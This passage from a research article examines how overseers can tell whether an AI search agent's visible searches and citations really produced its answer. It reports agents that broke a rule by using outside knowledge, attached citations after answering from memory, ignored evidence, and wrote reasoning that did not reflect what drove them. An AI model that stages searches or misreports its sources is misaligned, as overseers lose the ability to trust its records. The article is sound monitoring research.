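The formula is undefined when a query adds no new terms, and the researchers set CTAR to zero in those cases. A query that copies the previous one or only drops words from it therefore gets the same score as a query full of unexplained names, even though it has no new terms to trace. One example is the shortening of "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" to "Hitler's dictatorship".

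This probably explains much of the low figure for repetition. Pairs of queries with that label shared 82 percent of their words on average, which suggests that many were the same words again. Suppose, for illustration, that the pairs that weren't identical shared 40 percent of their words. If $z$ is the share of identical pairs, then

$$z + 0.4(1 - z) = 0.816 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z \approx 0.69$$

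All identical pairs score zero, so the others would need an average CTAR of about 68 percent, almost the same as for exploration, to produce the reported 20.92 percent. The real split could be quite different, but the 20.92 percent isn't evidence that agents ignore their results when they repeat themselves. The rule also lowers the overall average, since the other three types of move average 70 percent between them. It would be better to leave queries without new terms out of the calculation.

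Chance matches, by contrast, raise the score. Agents requested about 8 documents per query in fact-seeking sessions and about 37 in how-to sessions, so a new query term can easily appear in that much text by chance. For example, the query "Average temperature in Durban 2025" came after "Recent climate data Durban". Almost any set of pages about a city's climate will include "average" and "temperature", so these would count as adopted terms even if the agent had ignored every page.

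A shuffled-evidence control would show how much of the score is coincidence. An overseer would score the same query twice, once against the agent's own results and once against the results from a different session on a similar topic:

$$\text{Excess} = \text{CTAR}(\text{own results}) - \text{CTAR}(\text{another session's results})$$

If two of the three new terms in the Durban query appear in the agent's own results, and the same two appear in another agent's results about Cape Town, the excess is zero. *Agentic Search in the Wild* reports no such control, so we don't know how much of the 54.35 percent would remain after subtracting it. The higher score for all earlier results doesn't show that agents remember what they read several steps ago, because adding more text can raise the score but not lower it.

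Comparing each query only with the one before it can also make a repeated term count as new. Suppose an agent searches for "Nolan birthplace", then "Nolan parents", then "Nolan birthplace" again. In the third query, "birthplace" counts as new because it's missing from the second. The first set of results probably contains the word, since the agent searched for it, so the agent would get credit for adopting a word it had supplied itself. An overseer can avoid this by counting a term as new only if no earlier query contained it.

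The most serious gap is that the logs leave out the user's question, so query words taken from it, such as "director" and "birthplace", look unexplained unless they also appear in the results. CTAR also can't score the first query of a session, because the agent has retrieved nothing yet. An audit at Spotify showed that the first query can be the most revealing.

### What one untraceable name can reveal

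Movin and colleagues compared people with a GPT-5 agent in the Spotify app. They had the tasks, the agent's instructions and its logs, so they could tell when a term had no legitimate source. In pilot tests, GPT-5 could answer 7 of the 10 tasks without using the app, so the researchers told it not to use outside knowledge. They checked every run by hand and excluded the 11 they flagged for breaking this rule.

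One task was to play the most streamed song of an artist interviewed in a New York Times podcast about pop music. The agent was supposed to find out which podcast this was, and in some runs it searched for "new york times pop music podcast". In one flagged run, its first query was "popcast", the podcast's name. In a flagged run on a different task, it typed "the boy is mine" when the task mentioned only a duet by Brandy and Monica. In a third, it typed "lena raine" when the task described only a composer who worked on Minecraft. The other eight flagged runs came from two tasks, with four of the five runs flagged on each.

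An untraceable name like "popcast" shows both that the agent broke a rule and which step it skipped. The podcast task wasn't one of the seven that GPT-5 could answer unaided, so the model evidently knew the podcast but not the rest of the answer. Testing the model on the whole question beforehand would not have revealed this.

The flagged runs were also shorter, with a median of 7 actions compared with 11 for the others. Including them would have raised the agent's success rate from 56.4 to 62.0 percent, which means 9 of the 11 flagged runs succeeded. An overseer looking for long, messy or failed searches would have missed most of them. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since eight of the flagged runs were on two tasks that had only two compliant runs left for comparison. But the difference also fits the worry that an agent that already knows part of the answer will produce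 a tidier search.

The audit probably missed some cases. For example, if an agent knew the name "Popcast" but typed "new york times pop music podcast", its query would not have revealed that knowledge. Some of the same terms would have been unremarkable from a person. At least one participant also typed "the boy is mine", and nobody had told the participants to forget what they knew about music.

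### Which came first, the guess or the result?

If a record includes visible reasoning, an overseer can check where the key information in each query first appeared. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) calls a query *model-originated* if that information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and *retrieval-originated* if it first appeared in a retrieved document. For every model tested this way, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60 percent in later rounds.

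This doesn't contradict the CTAR figures. Suppose an agent writes "the director may be Christopher Nolan" before any result has mentioned him, then runs a search that returns his name, and then searches for "Christopher Nolan birthplace". CTAR counts both parts of the name as traced, even though the idea for the query came from the model.

A model-originated query can be a reasonable one. The questions in this test describe something through obscure clues, so guessing a candidate and then checking it is a sensible approach. As with repetition, the rise in later rounds may partly reflect which searches last that long. The method also depends on the agent writing down all its reasoning. If the agent guessed Nolan but didn't write that down, the query would count as retrieval-originated as soon as a result mentioned Nolan.

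How much an agent relies on memory also depends on its training. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) uses a language model to help judge whether the evidence for an answer came from retrieved documents or from the agent's memory. Across seven benchmarks, the evidence-driven rate was 29.9 percent under an existing training method and 41.9 percent under the paper's own method. Among correct trajectories, the rates were 59.4 and 70.2 percent. An overseer therefore needs a separate baseline for each agent, and a new one after each round of training. Training agents to get a high CTAR would make the score even less informative, because an agent could raise it by copying words from its results into its queries.

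Tracing queries can also show that a seemingly useless page helped the agent. *Bridge Evidence* points out that a document that answers nothing can still supply the term that makes the next query work. The article on Heath Ledger doesn't say where Christopher Nolan was born, but it names *The Dark Knight*, which the agent used in its second query. An overseer who checks only the claims in the final answer would see no reason for the agent to have opened the article.

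### Terms and claims in commercial chatbots

Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 chatbot conversations that, unlike the logs behind CTAR, include what the user wrote. In the first round of searching, about 80 percent of query terms could have come from the conversation history and about 30 percent from the latest message, with some overlap. The share that could only have come from what the model learned in training was small, but it grew over later rounds.

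Even after several rounds, ChatGPT and Claude took most of their new query terms from the conversation and few from the search results. Grok drew on the results much more. DeepSeek's exported data didn't include the queries. If an overseer had only the search log, many of ChatGPT's and Claude's terms could therefore look unexplained even though the user had typed them.

These figures have the same weakness as CTAR, because a long conversation will also contain many of the terms by chance. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't perfectly separate terms that came from results, from memory and from the model's reasoning. They also found the small share for parametric knowledge in everyday requests, which may need less guessing than the puzzles in *LiveBrowseComp*.

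To trace the claims in the answers, they fetched the pages the search had returned and had a language model judge whether any page supported each claim. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases, and other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. Another 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in uncited results, and 15 to 20 percent or more had no support in any of the pages. These ranges cover both the donated conversations and the controlled experiments with the same 1,000 prompts.

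A model with web access then rated how factual the claims were on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the donated conversations.

| What supported the claim | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The citation attached to it | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| A result the answer didn't cite | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
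| Nothing retrieved | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Claims without support got the lowest ratings on every platform, although the margin of error for Claude is wide. They also got the lowest ratings for all three models rated in the controlled experiments. Claims based on uncited results were rated about as highly as many cited ones, so a missing citation seems to be more of a problem for readers who want to check a claim than a sign that the claim is false.

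Part of the gap may come from the method. The rating model looked for evidence on the web, so it would probably give a lower score to a true claim that few pages mention. Such a claim is also less likely to appear in an agent's search results. Unsupported claims could therefore score lower even if they were no less accurate.

The categories also don't show where a claim came from. ChatGPT's searches returned dozens of pages per prompt, while its answers cited about four. With that many pages, one will often happen to support a claim that the agent made from memory. The researchers also fetched the pages after the conversations, so a claim that the agent did read on a page would look unsupported if the page had changed or disappeared by then.

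### When is it fine to answer from memory?

Agents can sometimes answer well from what they learned in training, even though unsupported claims get low ratings. In the controlled experiments, answers were rated more factual when models chose not to search than when they chose to. GPT-5.3-chat, for example, scored 3.97 without searching and 3.50 with it. That may be because the models searched on harder prompts. The researchers also turned search off for the prompts that a model had searched for, which is a better test because it compares answers to the same prompts. Ratings fell for three of the four models, as we'd expect if search helps, but rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had searched on most prompts.

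Memory also helps an agent search. The agent has to know that a biography is a good place to look for a birthplace, and that "born in" means much the same as "birthplace". People also bring such knowledge to their searches, which is one reason half of their new terms have no visible source. An agent that used only words from the question and the results would score very well on CTAR, but it couldn't try a synonym or test a hunch.

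When an agent uses memory, the record is misleading if it implies a different source and the overseer would have judged the answer differently knowing the real one. In the Spotify study, the source mattered because the researchers wanted to see how the agent found things in the app. An ordinary user who wanted to hear the song would probably have been glad that the agent already knew the podcast.

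Where the agent got a claim also matters when the answer could have changed. Suppose a user asks how many films Nolan has directed, and the agent remembers a number from training and cites an old biography that gives the same number. The cited page supports the number, but the user will assume that the agent looked for the current figure.

An undisclosed guess can also make a one-sided search look like an open one. If a user asks which of Nolan's films critics liked least, the agent might guess *Tenet* and search for "Tenet bad reviews". It will find some, as it would for almost any film. Each claim in the answer could then have a supporting citation, even though the agent never compared *Tenet* with another film. The overseer can see the problem only by noticing that the agent searched for "Tenet" before any source suggested it.

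An agent could disclose a guess in one line, such as "I think this is Popcast, so I'll check". The agent would run the same query, but an overseer would no longer mistake the guess for something the agent had read. The final answer could also mark which claims came from memory. But a model generates these labels the same way it generates the rest of its text, so an overseer can't simply trust them.

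An overseer checking a trajectory by hand could look for each name, date and number from the agent's queries in the user's messages, the agent's instructions and the results that entered its context. Rare terms such as "Popcast" are the best place to start because they seldom match by chance, whereas a word like "director" could appear in many unrelated pages. If a rare term has no source in a complete record, the agent probably remembered or guessed it, unless it worked the term out from something it had read, such as a birth year from someone's age.

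A term that does have a source is weaker evidence, because the agent may have known it already. An agent that remembers both Nolan and London could wait to use each name until the results mention it. Every query term and claim would then have a source, but an overseer would still have to change the results and rerun the search to find out whether the results affected the answer.

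## Does the search an agent shows actually produce its answer?

When researchers altered the pages that models read and asked the same question again, the models mostly followed the altered pages. But in the most direct test so far, 1 to 16 percent of claims, depending on the model, came from memory, and most models cited sources for those claims about as often as for the rest.

### Four ways a search can mislead

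The table uses invented versions of the search for Nolan's birthplace and assumes that the record is complete.

| What goes wrong | Example | What an overseer can find in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes its answer before searching | It knows "London" and searches anyway | Often nothing, sometimes a name in a query that no source had mentioned |
| The agent attaches a citation afterwards | It writes "London" from memory and cites a biography | Nothing, if the biography agrees |
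| The agent ignores evidence it retrieved | A biography mentions London, but the agent writes that it found no birthplace | The biography and the reasoning that contradicts it |
| The agent builds on an invention | It makes up a childhood in Leeds and starts searching Leeds hospitals | The unsupported claim and the later steps that depend on it |

In the first two cases the answer is usually correct, so no error alerts an overseer to the problem. The other two are easier to catch by reading the record, and they aren't always unfaithful in the strict sense. If the record shows the agent inventing Leeds and then answering "Leeds", the displayed steps did produce the answer.

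Agents other than Search-R1 also seem to ignore evidence often. *LiveBrowseComp* tested stronger agents and found that, after a search returned evidence for the right answer, they used it in their reasoning or answer within three rounds only 25 to 32 percent of the time. These figures could be too low, because some agents may have used evidence without writing about it.

### DeepHalluBench: checking every step

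In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six deep research agents, which are search agents that write long reports. They treat each trajectory as a loop in which the agent plans its next actions, including its queries, a search engine returns documents, and the agent summarizes the documents as claims. The last summary is the final report. They look for errors only in the planning and summarizing, because the search engine isn't part of the model.

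They sort the errors into four categories, abbreviated as PING, and call all of them hallucinations, although the word usually refers only to made-up content. The job search example is theirs, and the other examples are invented.

- **Propagation:** a later action builds on an earlier hallucination. Having made up Nolan's childhood in Leeds, the agent searches for hospitals there.
- **Intent:** the plan misreads the request or drops part of it. A user asks for full-time jobs, and the agent looks for jobs of any kind.
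- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it. It finds a biography of Nolan and summarizes only the film reviews.
- **Grounding:** nothing the agent retrieved supports a claim (*fabrication*), or the cited page doesn't support it (*misattribution*). The agent cites a Batman cartoon for Nolan's birthplace.

Most of these products don't provide structured logs, so the researchers reconstructed each trajectory from the product's web page. A language model then split each trajectory into single actions and claims, and the user's question into separate requirements.

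The system compares each claim in the report with the documents cited for it, and each intermediate claim with everything the agent retrieved. A small model accepts a claim if it is more than 99 percent confident that a passage supports it, and a larger model decides the other cases. If a cited claim fails, the system checks the uncited results too. If one of them supports the claim, the claim counts as a misattribution, and otherwise as a fabrication. If an intermediate claim fails, the system also checks it against the agent's earlier supported claims, because it may be a reasonable inference from them.

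For planning, a language model judges whether each action departs from the request or builds on a hallucinated claim. The system also counts the requirements that no action addressed.

To score neglected evidence, the system groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. An ignored group $c$ adds a penalty of

$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the group, $R_c$ is its rank, and $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent did use. The score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total. Suppose an agent retrieves three biographies (rank 1), two film reviews (rank 2) and one toy listing (rank 3). If it ignores only the biographies, the penalty is 3 × 2 / 1 = 6, which is the worst case, so it scores 1. If it ignores only the reviews, the penalty is 2 × 1 / 2 = 1, and it scores about 0.17. Ignoring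 only the toys costs nothing.

The claim checker was right 95.2 percent of the time on a standard fact-checking dataset and 87.3 percent on a scientific one. Two people reviewed 20 trajectories, and the researchers used the reviewers' corrections to improve the system. Over three rounds, the share of items with discrepancies fell from 71 to 4 percent. The researchers seem to have used the same trajectories each time, so the share would probably be higher on new ones.

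**Results.** All figures are percentages except the neglect score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglect score | Actions off request | Requirements missed | Actions built on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
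| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 0.48 | not visible | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

The table is more useful for comparing kinds of error than for estimating how often users will encounter them. Zhan and colleagues ran two other agents on about 320 candidate questions and kept the 75 that provoked the most hallucinations. They then added 25 unanswerable questions, made by changing a detail in solvable ones. The systems tested also date from 2025.

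No system did best on everything. Salesforce's agent neglected the least evidence, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it misattributed the most claims. It rejected 80 percent of the unanswerable questions, but answered none of the 25 comparable answerable ones. Gemini rejected none of the unanswerable questions.

Few actions relied on hallucinations, but an early hallucination can affect many later steps. In Gemini's and OpenAI's trajectories, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the search.

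DeepHalluBench checks whether the retrieved pages support the agent's claims, not whether the agent got the claims from them. If an agent remembers the answer "London", runs three sensible queries and cites a biography that supports it, it gets a perfect grounding score. The neglect score has the same limitation, because a passage counts as "used" if it supports something the agent claimed. DeepHalluBench can catch invented claims and ignored evidence, but it will miss an answer the agent chose before searching if the pages support that answer.

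### Anchoring, repetition and confirmation bias

Zhan and colleagues found that agents used far more passages from early searches than from late ones. The neglect score tended to rise later in the search even when the results became more relevant. They call this an *anchor effect* and suggest that agents settle on early evidence too soon. That may be right, but agents may also ignore late results because they no longer need them. An agent that has already confirmed Nolan's birthplace doesn't need a second biography, however relevant.

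They also report a *homogeneity bias*, a preference for evidence that many passages repeat. Among the most relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 84 percent of the small groups and 74 percent of the large ones. All six systems ignored a larger share of the small groups.

The counting method may partly explain this. A group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger group has more chances to count as used. Suppose an agent ignores each passage with probability 0.836, regardless of the others. It will then ignore 84 percent of single passages, but it will ignore both passages in only $0.836^2$, or 70 percent, of pairs. That gap is bigger than the reported one, even though this agent has no preference for repetition. Similar passages aren't independent, but the comparison needs to allow for group size before it can show a bias.

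*Confirmation bias* is people's tendency to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and discount evidence that doesn't. Neither DeepHalluBench finding shows this in agents, because the researchers didn't measure whether the ignored passages contradicted what the agent believed. They also didn't compare the agents with human searchers.

Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, describe a pattern closer to the human bias. An agent picks a candidate answer early, keeps looking for support and rarely tries to rule the candidate out. It then adds weak claims to its notes, which guide its next searches. To counter this, Dou and colleagues have separate agents look for evidence against each candidate.

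A direct test would give an agent a belief and then show it contrary evidence. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, came close to this. They recorded wrong answers that models gave without evidence, then put each one into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. They turned search off and supplied passages containing the right answer. Adding a confident earlier reply lowered the accuracy of the model Nemotron by 16.1 percentage points compared with supplying the same passages alone.

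When the user insisted on a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. When gpt-oss gave up a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the user's wrong one. This looks more like giving way to pressure than holding on to a belief.

### Taking the evidence away

The simplest causal test is to ask the same questions with search turned off. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with six models on hard search questions, giving each model four attempts per question. On average, the models answered 26.1 percent of the questions correctly at least once. The researchers then let the models search a document collection from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers. The average fell to 6.2 percent, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent.

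The paper concludes that agents often use search to confirm guesses from memory. The drop also shows that the search results affected the answers, because models that ignored the results and answered from memory would have scored about 26 percent again. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) similarly found that agents did much worse with shuffled search results than with none.

These are averages over many questions, so an overseer can't use them to determine what happened in one search. *Bridge Evidence* tested individual documents by deleting each one an agent had read, one at a time, and rerunning the rest of the search. It made 23,322 deletions in total.

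Deleting a document had a median effect of zero on the answer, the next query and the number of turns. About 37 percent of deletions made the search worse on balance, and 97 percent of the documents deleted in those cases had not helped a model given only the question and the document. Documents like the Heath Ledger article, which helps the agent without containing the answer, may therefore be common.

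However, the 37 percent may include many cases that are due to chance. Any change to the text can alter what a model does next, and the answers got slightly better on average after a deletion. The researchers could have estimated the effect of chance by also deleting clearly irrelevant documents.

An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the agent ignored the deleted page. If two biographies mention London, deleting either one changes nothing, and if the agent also remembers the answer, deleting both may not change it either.

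A page can also affect the search without affecting the answer. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) replaced an unhelpful excerpt with a useful one from the same page and let the agent continue. In one group of 11 tasks where the original excerpts left out all the useful passages, the success rate was 72.7 percent either way, but the average number of later searches fell from 10.2 to 5.6. Across all 55 tasks, the average fell from 9.7 to 6.4, although the margin of error includes no change. *CUE-R* (2026) makes the related point that removing, replacing or duplicating evidence can leave an answer correct but less well supported. An overseer who reruns a search should compare the whole trajectory, not just the final answer.

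### Changing a fact

A researcher can replace a fact with a false one instead of deleting it, so that the page conflicts with the agent's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six small open models in *Cited but Unused*. They gave each model a question and five passages, found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked again. If a passage now gives 1988 instead of 1970, a model that answers 1988 used the passage, while one that still answers 1970 used its memory.

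Among the classifiable cases, the share of claims drawn from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The share rose with size among the five Qwen models, reaching 13.3 percent for the largest, at about 15 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether the rise continues in today's much larger models. The tested models received fixed passages and didn't run their own searches.

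The apparent share of claims from memory depends heavily on how the passages are edited. In an early version, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year there. This roughly doubled the share. Larger date changes also raised the share for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 4.6 percent when the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years to 16.3 percent when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may well use a page in ordinary conditions but reject it when it gives an absurd date.

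The same model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. So if an overseer finds that an agent can answer "London" with search turned off, they have a reason to investigate, but they can't conclude that the agent ignored its search.

Deletion and replacement together are more informative than either is alone. Suppose an overseer reruns the search for Nolan's birthplace twice, once with "London" removed from every page and once with "London" changed to "Leeds".

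| London removed | London changed to Leeds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | "Leeds" | The agent depended on the pages |
| "London" | "London" | The agent relied on its memory |
| "London" | "Leeds" | The agent knew the answer but trusted the pages more |

In the last case, either the agent's memory or the pages could have produced the original answer, so there may be no clear fact about which one did. For most purposes, it's enough to know that the agent would have noticed if the pages had contradicted its answer.

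### Citations that come after the answer

Khan and Bhuyan's test copies four words of a model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited. They also ran it on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. All three started from the baseline model, so comparing them with that model isolates the effect of the training.

| Dataset | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
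|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage. The training didn't make citations more reliable, and R-Search did slightly worse. The test could only detect differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The researchers also turned off searching and gave every agent the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but left out whatever the agents do differently when they choose their own sources.

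The control shows how easily such a test can mislead. The researchers also put the four words into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the added words, the model had cited that passage every time, so the fact that it cited the passage in 79 to 90 percent of the new answers is not evidence of careless citation.

Abbas and colleagues looked at whether models cite sources for claims that come from memory. The four larger models gave a citation for 89 to 100 percent of these claims, within a few percentage points of the rate for claims from the passages. An overseer therefore learns almost nothing from a citation about whether the model used a source.

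They also ran a standard automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim, and it did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they have already written. That explanation doesn't fit their own test well, because they had removed the original number from every passage, and a good checker should have detected that the cited passage gave a different one. Their argument is much stronger for ordinary use, where the cited page often does agree with the remembered answer.

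### How far to trust the visible reasoning

An agent's visible reasoning has some influence on its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used questions that three models nearly always answered by including a particular item. After the researchers inserted a hint into the models' reasoning, the item appeared 73 to 92 percentage points less often. This shows that the reasoning text can change an answer, but not that it reports everything else that influenced the answer.

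The reasoning matters more on harder questions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicted models' final answers from their internal activations and by making them answer early. On easier questions, both methods often worked from the beginning of the reasoning, long before the text indicated an answer. On harder questions, the text indicated the answer about as soon as these methods could predict it. Nolan's birthplace is an easy question for a current model, so the line "I need to find the film first" is weak evidence that the agent needed to look anything up.

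Even when the reasoning matters, a reader may not be able to tell which parts do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reran small models from successive points in their solutions to math problems, 50 times from each point. They measured the importance of step $t$ as

$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1)$$

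In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark made no difference, but the second raised the probability of its final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that read the solutions were much worse at identifying the important steps than measurement noise alone would explain.

An overseer could apply the same formula to a search, but would have to turn off the search tool for the reruns. Otherwise, an agent that reliably finds London by searching will have a high probability of answering "London" before its first query, just like one that remembers it. With the tool off, if the probability jumps after the agent reads the biography, the biography affected the answer, but if it was near 100 percent all along, the agent didn't need the search.

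The problem persists in newer models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reviews the reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations, and that the model was substantially better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model that can disguise its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. No leading developer reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and none of these results is specifically about search.

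### Why looking human is not enough

Two agents can produce identical trajectories even when only one of them would change its answer if the pages changed. Any measure of how human a search looks depends only on the trajectory, so it must give both agents the same score. A search can therefore look human without being faithful. Faithful searches can also look nothing like a person's, as with the batch of twenty queries.

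Rerunning a search with altered pages is stronger evidence because it tests directly whether the answer depends on them. It isn't conclusive, though, because the rerun may differ by chance, and a result for one fact is weak evidence about the others in a long report. An agent may also detect the change. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases, the largest Qwen model gave the altered number but also gave the one it remembered and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

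For Nolan's birthplace, an overseer could change London to another plausible city in every page, title and snippet, and rerun the search several times with and without the change. If the agent keeps answering "London" and citing the biography without comment, the citation is misleading. If it answers "London" and explains that the biography disagrees with what it remembers, it has also relied on memory, but the overseer can see that from the answer.

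## How well could a human baseline detect odd or unfaithful searches?

Rerunning a search with altered pages takes time and money, so an overseer of thousands of searches has to choose which to rerun. A human baseline could help by scoring each search by how much it differs from a person's. Nobody seems to have tested models of human search for this purpose. Detectors with other baselines catch many kinds of broken agent runs, but most of the searches flagged by a human baseline would probably be faithful.

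### Scoring one search

An overseer can turn a search into a chain of moves, such as *change* and *return*, and look up how often people make each move in a transition matrix like the one from 2006. If the search makes $n$ moves $m_1, \dots, m_n$ after the start ($m_0$), and $P_H$ is the probability of a move in human sessions, the anomaly score is the average surprise per move:

$$S = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P_H(m_t \mid m_{t-1})$$

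The overseer flags every search that scores above some threshold. As an invented example, suppose that people follow a *start* with a *change* 30 percent of the time. After a *change*, they make another *change* 30 percent of the time, *return* to an old query 5 percent of the time and *end* the search 40 percent of the time. After a *return*, they make a *change* 20 percent of the time and *end* the search 30 percent of the time. Other moves make up the rest.

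| Search | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Joker search: start, change, change, end | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036 | 1.1 |
| A loop: start, change, return, change, return, end | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.000045 | 2.0 |
| A long search: start, nine changes, end | 0.3⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 0.000008 | 1.2 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the overseer would flag only the loop. The score has to be an average because the long search has the lowest probability of the three even though none of its moves is unusual. But one bizarre move among fifty ordinary ones barely changes an average, so the overseer should also look at the most surprising move in each search.

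A move that nobody made in the human data would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits transition matrices to agents' runs, avoids this by adding one to every count. For example, if seven moves are possible after a *return*, and people made 93 moves there, none of them an *add*, the estimated probability of an *add* is (0 + 1)/(93 + 7), or 1 percent.

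The paper also tests whether the previous move alone is enough to predict the next one. With seven kinds of move, a one-step model has 7 × 6 = 42 free probabilities, and a two-step model has 49 × 6 = 294. Under the paper's criterion, the two-step model is worth using only if it raises the log-likelihood of the data by more than 252, the difference in free probabilities. The paper uses its chains to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed within a given number of steps, not whether its searches are faithful.

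A staged version of the Joker search, with the same three queries, would also score 1.1.

### Comparing faithful with unfaithful searches

To judge whether a search $\tau$ is unfaithful, an overseer would ideally know how much more often unfaithful agents produce such a search than faithful ones do:

$$\Lambda(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid \text{unfaithful})}{P(\tau \mid \text{faithful})}$$

This is a likelihood ratio. If both probabilities are right, no other test catches more unfaithful searches at the same rate of false alarms (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

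Suppose that after a *change*, faithful agents *return* 20 percent of the time and *end* 30 percent of the time, while unfaithful agents *return* 2 percent and *end* 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that the other moves in the table are equally common in both groups. The ratio is then 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the Joker search and (0.02/0.2)² = 0.01 for the loop. So a faithful agent is a hundred times more likely than an unfaithful one to produce the loop, which the human baseline flagged, and the tidy Joker search is slightly suspicious. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because an agent that already has the answer doesn't run into dead ends.

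*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) calculates a similar ratio for whole trajectories, comparing their probabilities under a model before and after training. On a set of command-line tasks, the trained model's individual actions were still plausible under the original model, so a monitor that judged one step at a time might have detected little. The researchers could calculate both probabilities because they had both models. An overseer has no model of the unfaithful agent and would have to estimate how it behaves from labeled examples of faithful and unfaithful searches.

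Labels are easier to get when the problem is visible in the record. *SafetyDrift* (2026) used 285 labeled runs to estimate how agents move between levels of risk, from "safe" to "violated". From the "mild" level, for instance, agents went straight to a violation 13 percent of the time. But no single step of a staged search looks unfaithful, so the labels would have to come from causal tests. If 1 percent of searches are unfaithful, an overseer would have to test about 10,000 to find 100 examples. It would be easier to give agents the answer in advance and tell them to search anyway, but they may search differently from agents that stage a search unprompted.

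### When unfaithful searches are rare

Suppose an overseer monitors 10,000 searches, of which 1 percent are unfaithful. The detector catches 80 percent of the unfaithful searches and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the faithful ones. These rates are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Faithful | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

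Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about 14 percent. In general, if $b$ is the share of searches that are unfaithful, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the false alarm rate,

$$P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent.

A detector this accurate would still be useful for choosing what to rerun. The overseer could find 80 unfaithful searches by rerunning the 575 flagged ones, whereas finding 80 at random would take about 8,000 reruns. But it would be unfair to treat a flag as an accusation, since six out of seven flags would be wrong.

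The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on how common unfaithful searches are. If 16 percent of searches were unfaithful, about 75 percent of the flags would be right. An overseer could therefore raise that share by first asking the model each question with search turned off, then scoring only the searches on questions it could already answer, where unfaithful searches should be more common.

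### Where the false alarms and misses would come from

A false alarm rate of 5 percent is optimistic for a human baseline, because faithful agents differ from people in many ways. An agent can send a query a fraction of a second after the last one, write a query as long as a paragraph, or open ten pages where a person would open one, because these actions take it little effort. *Agentic Search in the Wild* also mentions earlier comparisons in which people and agents differed in how broad their queries were and how they used context.

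Parallel queries are a particular problem for transition matrices. If a log lists five queries from one batch as a sequence, the detector will score four *changes* in a row, as if the agent had reacted to four bad lists of results.

None of these habits has much to do with faithfulness. If 100 of 10,000 searches were unfaithful, and a score based on these habits flagged 90 percent of both faithful and unfaithful searches, the overseer would get 90 correct flags and 8,910 false alarms. One percent of the flags would be correct, which is no better than picking searches at random.

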